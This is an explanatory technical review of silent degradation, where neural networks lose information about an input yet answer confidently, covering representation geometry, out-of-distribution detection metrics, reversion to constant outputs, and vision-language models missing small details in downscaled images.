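# Finding the inputs on which a model's internal representations degrade while its outputs stay confident

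## Representations, confidence and what counts as degradation

Silent degradation is a failure in which a neural network has lost information it needs about an input and still answers with high confidence. It matters because many systems use confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, look again or call in a person, and confidence barely changes during these failures.

Suppose someone gives a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) an 8000 by 6000 pixel drone photo of a parking lot and asks the colour of a car that is 20 pixels wide. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) traced how the service behind Anthropic's Claude models shrinks the photo before the model receives it, leaving the car about 6 pixels wide. When a detail is lost this way, models sometimes reply that the image does not show enough to tell. Other times they give a wrong answer with high stated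 confidence, which Google's Gemini models did far more often than Claude in these tests. Someone who reads only "red, 90% sure" cannot tell whether any colour information about that car reached the model.

### From pixels to a probability

A network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, usually adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The full vector of activations for one input, or for one piece of it, is the representation at that layer.

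A vision-language model has many such vectors at each layer. Its vision encoder computes one for each small patch of the image, and a projection maps these into the language model's space for words, producing the visual tokens. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that, in the usual layout, a visual token holds only information from the image at every layer, because the visual tokens come before the question and the computation for each token uses only the tokens before it.

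The last step is simpler than the rest. In an image classifier, the final linear layer multiplies the last representation h by one weight vector per class and adds that class's bias. This gives one score per class, the logit:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Output confidence is normally the largest of these probabilities. It depends on the input only through h, so two inputs with the same h have the same confidence, even if the inputs themselves are different.

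Language models complicate this a little. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model writing its answer token by token produces a new probability distribution at every step, and researchers must choose how to combine them. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which a single low-probability token can pull down. Vohra and Xu instead asked each model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. That number is generated text and may not match the model's token probabilities.

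### Displacement, shrinkage and merging

A two-dimensional example shows how a representation can degrade. Suppose a classifier sorts cars into red and blue. Its final layer has weights (1, 0) for red and (−1, 0) for blue, and no biases. Familiar red cars have representations centred on (3, 0) and familiar blue cars on (−3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A red car at (3, 0) gets logits of 3 and −3, so the softmax gives red a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶), or 0.998.

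If that representation moves to (3, 8), the logits stay at 3 and −3 and confidence stays at 0.998, because both weight vectors multiply the second coordinate by zero. But the point lies 8 standard deviations from the class mean, where fewer than one familiar input in ten trillion would fall if the scatter follows a bell curve. This is displacement, which a distance measured in standard deviations (the idea behind the Mahalanobis distance) detects.

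Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, show that if a layer with weight matrix W has more inputs than outputs, some nonzero vectors z satisfy Wz = 0. Adding λz to the layer's input h then leaves Wh unchanged for any λ, however large. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, maps 2,048 features to 1,000 classes, so a representation can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting the output.

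It's less clear that (3, 8) is a bad representation. Its first coordinate is intact, and the answer "red" may well be correct. But we no longer have evidence for trusting that answer, because training fitted the weights only to points near the horizontal axis, and a first coordinate of 3 may not mean the same thing so far above it.

In shrinkage, the representation loses magnitude. At (0.2, 0), the logits are 0.2 and −0.2 and confidence falls to 0.60, so here the problem does show in the output. *NECO* (2023) proposes a detector based on the same pattern for unfamiliar images, which should project close to zero on the main directions of the familiar data.

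But that visibility depends on the biases. If red has a bias of 2 and blue has a bias of −2, a blue car at (−3, 0) is still classified as blue, with a probability of 0.88. If its representation shrinks to (−0.2, 0), the biases outweigh it and the same car is classified as red, with a probability of 0.97.

Merging is the hardest of these to detect. Suppose the model maps both red and blue cars to (3, 0). It then labels them all "red" with confidence 0.998, and they all sit exactly on the mean of the familiar red cars, so neither confidence nor distance reveals the problem. No other score computed from this layer would reveal it either, because the score would be the same for both colours. A monitor would have to use an earlier layer, a different encoder or the image itself.

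van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, drew this happening. They trained a network on two blobs of points in a plane and then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. With nothing to hold it back, the network squeezed the plane onto a single line, and a starred point from an empty region ended up on top of one of the classes. They call this feature collapse.

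Classifiers are meant to merge some representations, so whether merging counts as degradation depends on the task. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse with neural collapse, the tendency of trained classifiers to give all members of a class nearly the same vector. Giving two tabby cats identical representations does no harm if the network only has to label them "cat", but it does if the network has to tell which one has a torn ear.

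What counts as degradation also depends on which vector one reads. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of images that had nearly identical vectors in CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions (cosine similarity above 0.95), but clearly different vectors in an encoder trained on images alone (below 0.6). People answered 95.7% of simple questions about the differences correctly. Most vision-language models of the time scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing when the answers for both images in a pair must be correct.

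*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) shows that CLIP's image encoder often preserves differences between images that CLIP itself fails to distinguish. On photos that differ only in whether one object is to the left or the right of another, CLIP chose the right caption 49.0% of the time but got both photos of a pair right only 1.9% of the time. This is the pattern to expect from merging, since a system that cannot separate two images gives the same answer for both and is right about exactly one. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on the same frozen encoder, got 93.2% of the pairs right. CLIP compares one summary vector per image, while LLaVA takes in all 576 patch vectors. A version of LLaVA trained on the summary vector alone scored only 8.7%, against 68.9% for a matched version trained with patches, so the images had merged in the summary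 vector but were still separate in the patch vectors.

Crossing the state of the representation with the state of the output gives four cases:

| | Confident output | Unsure output |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound representation** | Ordinary success, or an error in using good evidence | Real ambiguity, such as a photo with several valid labels |
| **Degraded representation** | Silent degradation: (3, 8), or two colours merged at (3, 0) | Visible failure: (0.2, 0) without biases |

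A rule that defers whenever confidence is low handles the right-hand column, but it also makes some unnecessary referrals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that image classifiers had much lower confidence on photos to which human annotators had given several labels, even though the photos came from the same collection the classifiers had trained on. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the data and more training would not remove it, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A confidence threshold entirely misses silent degradation, the lower-left cell.

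### Unusual, degraded and wrong

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than some reference data. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) classifies these shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, only the input distribution P(X) changes, as when the same cars and pedestrians appear in weather or light that the training set lacked. In a semantic shift, the label distribution P(Y) changes too, as when a kangaroo appears in front of a driving system trained on city traffic. Whether an input counts as OOD depends on the reference data, since a kangaroo would be much less unusual in a sample of driving from rural Australia than in one from Hamburg.

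Whether an input is unusual in this sense depends on where it came from. Degradation is a property of a vector inside the network, and wrongness is a property of the answer. People treat one as a proxy for another because they often occur together, but each also occurs without the other two.

Typing errors can make an input unusual without degrading the model's representations of it. Yadav and colleagues swapped letters in school mathematics problems and gave them to LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes. A probe on the hidden states distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones almost perfectly. Accuracy fell from 56% on the clean problems to 37% on the corrupted ones. Guessing rarely solves such problems, so when the model solved a corrupted one, its representations must still have contained the information it needed.

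The car in the drone photo can be degraded without being unusual or leading to a wrong answer. *GeoScope* (2026) gives a median vehicle size of 30 pixels in one collection of drone images and 18 pixels in crops from another aerial collection, so a 20-pixel car is ordinary. If shrinking has erased the car's colour and the model says "white", the answer may still be right because white is a popular colour for cars. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the information needed for it was present. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put visual questions to leading models of late 2025 without supplying any images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images, often while describing pictures that did not exist.

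An answer can also be wrong when the input is ordinary and the representation is sound. Veikherman and colleagues asked two small open models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photos, and checked whether the visual tokens covering the object favoured the correct value over the alternatives. By their estimate, 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B were utilisation failures, in which the tokens favoured the correct value but the model failed to use that evidence.

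A probe can miss evidence or be fooled by a coincidence, so Veikherman and colleagues also derive bounds on the share of errors in which the evidence was present. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in a fraction m of the errors, and in a larger fraction m′ once the object has been blurred or partly covered. Then at least 1 − m/m′ of the errors had the evidence, provided that blurring or covering the object causes no more misses than a real absence would. The cautious lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. The models tested are older ones with 7 billion parameters, and the shares may differ in current models. Still, the bounds are high enough that one shouldn't infer a degraded representation from a wrong answer.

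A representation can look degraded at one layer and not at another, even within a single error, so a claim of degradation is incomplete unless it names a layer and a task. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures altered so that the number of some familiar feature differs from what people expect, and trained a probe at every layer to read off the count. In 62.5% of the cases where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the expected number instead of the true one, the true count had more than 50% probability at some intermediate layer where the probe read counts accurately. Later layers then favoured the expected number.

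### Scoring a detector

Papers on detecting any of these conditions often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad input scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

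When the representations of unfamiliar inputs merge with those of familiar ones, the AUROC for separating the two falls towards 0.5, the level of chance. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose representations fell among the cats. A distance score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. High accuracy on familiar inputs does not rule this out. One model tested by van Amersfoort and colleagues classified 93.6% of its familiar images correctly but distinguished them from photos of house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.498.

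An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing what the score is meant to distinguish. In the typing-error experiment, the score that detected corrupted text almost perfectly was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale, so it does not measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Yadav and colleagues rescaled LLaDA's confidence on the corrupted problems and cut its calibration error from 0.610 to 0.133, but the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones stayed at 0.575 because rescaling did not change the order of the scores.

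The false-alarm rate at 95% recall better reflects an operator's experience. It is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags when its threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of the bad ones. If 100 inputs in 10,000 are bad, a 30% false-alarm rate produces 2,970 false alarms alongside 95 justified ones, so about one alarm in 32 is justified.

Papers on OOD detection often report the false-alarm rate at 95% recall with familiar inputs, rather than unfamiliar ones, as the positives. Li, Lu and colleagues set their threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that are also accepted. That share averages over 60% for scores based on a classifier's outputs. With unfamiliar inputs as the positives, the same result is a 5% false-alarm rate and less than 40% recall, which is a different point on the ROC curve from the false-alarm rate at 95% recall.

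## What happens inside a network as inputs become less familiar

Two lines of research give conflicting predictions about how a network responds to inputs far from its training data. The first is that its confidence rises, up to near certainty. The second is that its outputs drift towards a single default answer for all unfamiliar inputs, usually one with low confidence. If the second were always right, silent degradation would be rare, because confidence would usually fall as the network's representations lost information.

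### Rising confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the main result on the first side. It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within region l, its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

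f(x) = V_l x + a_l

For almost any input x, the scaled input αx eventually enters a region it never leaves as α grows, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From there every logit changes at a constant rate, so the softmax probability of the class with the fastest-growing logit approaches 1. If the red logit grows by 0.5 per unit of α and the blue one by 0.3, and we ignore the constants, red has a probability of 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way of calibrating confidence, only means that α has to be larger to reach the same probability.

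The theorem requires the very weak condition that no region's matrix V_l has two identical rows, since the scores of two classes could then grow at the same rate. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit, which is a more serious restriction. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also does not cover standard transformers, because attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear.

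Still, inputs don't have to be enormous to produce high confidence. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. After they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, both networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the images.

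Confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images was lower. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on new photos of the kinds it was trained on and 80.0% on photos of house numbers. The drop was in the right direction, but so small that a confidence threshold accepting 95% of the familiar photos also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers.

### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this drop belongs to a general pattern. As inputs become more unusual, outputs approach what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

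f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

Here y_1 to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss, the penalty that training minimises. The solution depends on the loss:

| Loss | What the network outputs | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
| Mean squared error | A number, or one number per option | The average training label |
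| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A mean and a spread | The mean and spread of the training labels |

For example, if 70% of the training cars are red and the rest are blue, a model that always gives red a probability of p has an average loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a small transformer for text. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as noise on CIFAR-10 photos or blur on faces. Others were natural. Networks trained on photos of objects were tested on sketches of the same kinds of object, and networks trained on skin images from one country were tested on images of patients from another.

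They scored how unusual each test set was by training a second, simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The score is the average probability this classifier gives to "test set" on test inputs, so 0.5 means it can't tell the two sets apart and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Across all three losses, test sets with higher scores had outputs closer to the constant solution. Networks that predicted a spread predicted a larger one as the test sets became more unusual, so the trend was not just all outputs getting smaller.

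Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be high for data the network should handle well, such as a test set of only red cars when the training set was mixed. The score also describes whole datasets, so the trend is weak evidence about any single input. For one dataset, of Amazon reviews, they kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified. Wrong answers tend to be less confident anyway, so I would give that result less weight than the others.

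### How the signal fades

Kang and colleagues propose an explanation in which the shrinkage described earlier builds up over many layers. Training makes each weight matrix respond mainly to the few directions that familiar inputs use. An unfamiliar input's representation lies partly outside those directions, so each layer passes less of it to the next. By the last layers, little of the input is left, and the biases determine the output.

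They checked each step on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photos. In the later layers, the product of the weights and the representation shrank in magnitude as the shift grew, and the drop grew from layer to layer. The share of the representation lying in the directions that the weights amplify most also fell. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases to determine the output, the result was close to the constant solution. In a larger network trained on ImageNet photos, the product shrank in the same way on sketches and artistic renditions.

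Signal losses compound across layers. If each of four layers passes on half as much signal from an unfamiliar input as from a familiar one, a sixteenth as much remains after the fourth. In the example of red and blue cars, that would shrink (3, 0) to about (0.19, 0), where the classifier gives red a probability of only 59%. But the displaced car at (3, 8) kept its full signal.

The theory behind this is suggestive but not general. Kang and colleagues show that when very deep and wide simplified ReLU networks are trained in infinitely small steps, each layer comes to respond to little more than one direction. If the representation at any layer lacks that direction, the network's output is close to zero. If the final layer has a bias, the training examples nearest the decision boundary determine it. That bias matches the constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as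 the whole training set, which isn't guaranteed.

There are also clear exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits adversarially, using the network's gradients to find changes that would mislead it, the representations grew in every layer and the outputs moved away from the constant. Their network for estimating age from faces behaved as predicted on blurred photos. But when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values across the image, the representations grew and the predicted ages rose. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

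I think these exceptions explain most of the disagreement between the two lines of research. Confidence depends on how strongly an input activates the directions that the weights are sensitive to, and unusual inputs can do this weakly or strongly. Blurring or redrawing an object tends to weaken the activation, while multiplying an image by α or searching for an adversarial input strengthens it. Hein and colleagues also ran an adversarial search from noise images, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence rose from 82.5% to 100%, although the resulting images looked nothing like photos.

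Networks that output an unbounded number can fail more visibly. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small networks to the function x² between −3 and 3. Above x = 3, a ReLU network continues in a straight line, roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36. A network using GELU, a smoother activation function common in transformers, predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

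Rocha and colleagues claim divergence only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, and accept that other networks often converge on a constant. One reason they give is that softmax outputs cannot diverge. This is true of the probabilities, but the logits used to compute them can still grow without limit, which is how the ReLU classifiers reach near certainty.

### Making abstention the default

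If a network falls back on a predictable answer, a designer can try to make that answer a safe one. Kang and colleagues did this with a task in which a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. With a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is positive only if p is above 0.8.

The network predicts the reward for choosing each class and for abstaining, and the system picks the option with the highest prediction. Because training minimises the mean squared error, the best constant prediction for each option is its average reward. A correct choice earns 1, a wrong one earns −4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class is right a tenth of the time, so it earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. A network that has lost its input signal and reverted to these averages will therefore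 abstain, even though its training included no unfamiliar images.

Kang and colleagues compared the reward predictor with an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. On familiar images, the two earned similar rewards. As the images became more unusual, the reward predictor abstained more often and its advantage in reward grew, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The reward predictor also came much closer to the performance of an "oracle", a classifier that they calibrated on the shifted images and that abstained when its confidence fell below the best threshold.

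The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline, however, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data and Kang and colleagues gave it no confidence threshold. A fairer comparison would be the same classifier with a threshold of 0.8 and calibration on familiar data only. Kang and colleagues do not claim to have the best method. Their experiment supports the narrower point that two systems that do equally well on familiar inputs can behave very differently on unfamiliar ones because they were trained with different losses.

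### Language models

Language models are pretrained on a very large body of text, then fine-tuned on examples of good answers, and it is not obvious which stage would supply the constant. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, proposes that it comes from the fine-tuning questions that the pretrained model could not answer. Fine-tuning can't easily teach the model those answers one by one, but it can lower the loss by teaching the best blind guess for the whole group.

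One experiment used Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions. One model was fine-tuned on data in which the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on data in which those answers were all B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

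Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a model on open trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, how often the model gave the reply no longer depended on familiarity. A model fine-tuned on the true answers to all the questions gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.

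They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options then has an average reward of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when the reward for abstaining was −3 and abstained when it was 0. So the reversion pattern carries over to language models, at least in their outputs. But these experiments used an old 7-billion-parameter model, and they don't show that its representations shrink.

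Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* that the last hidden state becomes sparser as tasks get harder, meaning that a few coordinates hold more of its squared magnitude. This held for harder mathematics, extra answer options, longer contexts and passages that contradict what the model has learned. But the measure is a ratio, so it stays the same if every coordinate shrinks by the same factor. The effect is also noisy on single inputs and can be small. In a model they trained from scratch on artificial facts, the top 5% of coordinates held 29.6% of the squared magnitude for memorised facts and 30.1% for the hardest ones.

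Language models normally rescale the last representation to a standard size before computing logits. Suppose the car classifier rescaled every representation to length 3. The shrunken car at (0.2, 0) would go back to (3, 0), and its confidence would return from 0.60 to 0.998. The displaced car at (3, 8) would become about (1.05, 2.81), and its confidence would fall from 0.998 to 0.89. With normalisation, shrinking a representation does not change confidence, but adding a large component in directions the output weights do not use lowers it. Rescaling cannot restore the share of a representation that lies in the directions the weights do use, which may be why Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in small image networks with layer normalisation.

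Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that language models use this effect to regulate their confidence. Certain neurons in the last layer lengthen the representation in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. Normalisation then scales down the rest of the representation, which lowers confidence with little change to which word is most likely. They also found that when Pythia 410M, a small open model, was less certain, its predictions were closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text, which are the optimal constant solution for predicting the next token.

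A model's activations can clearly show that an input is unfamiliar even when its answer barely does. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Measures of how concentrated the activations were before the first word of the answer separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. For athletes, the uncertainty of the first output token separated them with an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.83. Two thirds of the 2,520 sampled replies about athletes concerned obscure or invented ones, but the models declined to answer in only 2 of the 2,520.

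Other models do use this signal to refuse questions. Ferrando (2024) found directions in a model's activations that mark whether it recognises a person or film, and showed that changing the activations along these directions could make it refuse questions about ones it recognised. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Gemma-4-12B. Pushing its activations far enough towards "unfamiliar" made it refuse every question about well-known people. With the opposite push, it refused no questions about unknown or invented people. Random pushes of the same size produced incoherent text and no refusals in Polish. The Polish models also had a clear familiarity signal, so they probably lacked training that connected it to refusal.

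### When the loss shows at the output

Degradation is easiest to see in a classifier with balanced classes when the input signal fades and nothing restores it. With ten equally common classes, confidence then falls toward 10%.

The degradation stays hidden if the constant output is a confident answer. For example, if an inspection system trained on parts of which 99% were sound reverts to the constant solution, it will call an unrecognisable part sound with 99% confidence. The abstention design has the same weakness. Always answering with a class that makes up a share q of the training labels earns an average reward of 5q − 4, so once q exceeds 0.8 the default is to answer with that class rather than abstain. These experiments would not reveal the problem because their image datasets are balanced.

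Rocha and colleagues argue that convergence to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than divergence, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an extreme one. For example, an age estimator that falls back on the average age of its training faces might output 33, which would give users little reason to check it. If the model was trained on squared error, it also has no measure of uncertainty that could alert them.

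Blind guesses are harder to detect in free text. A language model that is guessing may spread its probability over hundreds of plausible names, but the reader sees only the one it wrote. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the larger ones repeated themselves less and produced more false statements, along with more correct ones. Because repetition is easy to spot, the fallback was harder to notice in the larger models.

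Even when the constant output has low confidence, the model's confidence falls only if the signal weakens. Impulse noise on a face gave the age estimator a strong but wrong signal. Merged representations, such as the blue car at (3, 0), can produce an equally strong signal.

Most of the image experiments above also changed the whole picture. If one tiny car has lost its colour in an otherwise ordinary photo of a parking lot, there is little reason to expect the network's overall signal to weaken, or its confidence to drop with it.

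## Small details in large images

The colour of a tiny car can be lost at several points between a photo and an answer. The service that hosts the model may shrink the file, or the vision encoder may not preserve the colour in the visual tokens. The language model may also not pick it up through attention, the mechanism that lets the computation for one token use information from others. Where the colour is lost determines whether anyone can recover it and whether a monitor inside the network could detect the loss.

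### Resizing

Each service that Vohra and Xu tested limits images differently. Anthropic's shrinks an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Google's gives Gemini at most 1,120 tokens per image unless the caller changes a setting. OpenAI's leaves images at full size by default, but returns an error for any that would need more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, including the 8000 by 6000 photo of the parking lot.

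A caller who gets an error knows that the model has not received the photo, but shrinking normally gives no warning. It blends neighbouring pixels, so two photos that differ only in fine detail can become identical, and the network then computes the same representation for both. This happens before the first layer, so a better network could not undo it. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) show in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* that enlarging the shrunken image or drawing a grid on it adds no information about the objects. A crop from the original file can add such information.

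### Tokens per object

A detail that survives shrinking may still cover only part of one token. Shi and colleagues measure this with S, the number of tokens an object spans along one side:

S = m · s / t

Here m is the object's size in original pixels, s is the number of pixels the model receives per original pixel along one side, and t is the width of a token in pixels. A caller can estimate S from the image size and the service's rules before sending the image.

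A drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels contains 86.5 million pixels. A model that accepts 2,500 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels receives at most 2,500 × 32² = 2.56 million, so s = √(2.56 / 86.5) ≈ 0.172. A symbol 74 pixels wide in the drawing shrinks to about 13 pixels, and S = 74 × 0.172 / 32 ≈ 0.40. Claude's service multiplies the width of the 20-pixel car in the parking lot by about 0.28, so the car's S is lower, at 20 × 0.28 / 28 = 0.2 tokens.

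Raising S is expensive because tokens cover an area. To show a whole image of W by H pixels at a given S takes at least

(W · H / m²) · S²

tokens. For the drawing at S = 1.5, that is a little over 35,000, or fourteen times what the model accepts in one image. Doubling the token limit raises S by only 41%.

How large S needs to be depends on the model. Shi and colleagues sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Each request showed an image and an example of a target, and asked for the position of every instance. On artificial test images, the S at which a model found half the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28. Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76 to reach 0.9 on both recall (the share of targets found) and precision (the share of reported positions that are right), while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29 with the same number of tokens per image. A low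 S is therefore a reason to suspect that the information has been lost, but doesn't prove it.

When a single call has too much to search and report, models also miss objects that are large enough to recognise. Shi and colleagues kept the image size, S and the number of tokens fixed and changed only the number of targets. Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two, but only 22% when there were 96. In another test, they packed eight tiles of a drawing into one image without changing the scale, and GPT-5.6's recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47. Half of the packed images contained four targets or fewer, so having to list many answers can't fully explain the drop.

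The model's output doesn't show that it missed any symbols. In the test with up to 96 targets, 335 of 336 calls ended normally and returned what looked like a complete list. Similarly, a driving system's list of objects doesn't show that it missed a pedestrian.

### Reading printed codes

Vohra and Xu measured the effect of shrinking with a reading test. Each image showed a random five-character code on a small white label, inside a thick red ring that made the label easy to find. They printed the codes at ten sizes, with capitals from 4 to 128 pixels tall, on plain grey canvases of four sizes. Each character could be any of 22, so guessing a whole code correctly was almost impossible.

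The table shows the height, in pixels of the original image, at which each model read capital letters correctly half the time at default settings or their equivalent. The column headings give the length of the canvas's long side.

| Model | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
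| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

For Claude, shrinking explains most of this. Vohra and Xu repeated the exam under the tighter limits of earlier Claude models, which reduce the pixels per side by a factor of 1.74 on the two largest canvases. If only shrinking mattered, text would have to be 1.74 times taller to remain readable. On the largest canvas, the measured height ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, but on the next largest it was only about 1.55 for both.

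Qwen's host leaves the three smaller canvases at full size, yet the minimum height at which the code was readable rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them. Shrinking can't explain this rise, so something later in the processing must have made the code harder to read.

The models rarely claimed to have read codes that were far too small. When the text was less than half the readable height, no model read any code correctly. Sonnet and Sol stated high confidence 98% of the time, but always in the judgment that the code was unreadable. The other five models claimed to have read the code, or stated high confidence, at most 14% of the time.

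### What models answer when the detail is gone

The models differed more on real photos. Vohra and Xu took 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects from three public benchmarks and added an answer option for when the image does not show enough detail to tell. They sent each photo once whole and once as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original file. Tiling raised accuracy from 72.4% to 83.5% for Sonnet and from 68.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, largely because OpenAI's service had rejected 215 of the whole photos.

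The most informative questions are those a model got right with tiles and wrong with the whole photo. In these cases the file contained the detail, and the model most likely lost it somewhere between the input and its answer. Vohra and Xu count an answer as confident if the model states a confidence of 70 or more out of 100.

| Model | Said it could not tell | Wrong, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence |
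|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

All four models reported the problem about half the time. When they guessed instead, Claude usually stated low confidence, while Gemini always stated high confidence. So a similar loss of detail can be apparent from one model's answers but often not from another's.

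These results call for some caution because Vohra and Xu collected only one answer per question, with every model at a low reasoning setting. Some of these cases are luck, since each model also got between 8 and 37 questions right with the whole photo and wrong with tiles. A stated confidence of 70 may not mean the same thing for different vendors' models. The answer format probably matters too, because Gemini rarely claimed to read codes it couldn't read. Vohra and Xu suggest that a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess, while a code has to be read exactly.

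They also looked for a way to tell when a photo needs tiling. One method checked each photo before the call, using the image size, the service's rules and the model's readable text height to predict whether a detail 16 pixels tall would survive. For Claude and Gemini, the check passed at least 96% of the photos unchanged, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with tiling every photo. The check's standard was too low, because reading clean printed text half the time takes much less detail than answering a question about an object. In the one benchmark that marks its targets, the median target was 36 pixels across its shorter side, and tiling still raised Claude's and Gemini's accuracy by 8 to 18 points. A stricter check, for details of 8 pixels, recovered about half of the gain from tiling for Claude.

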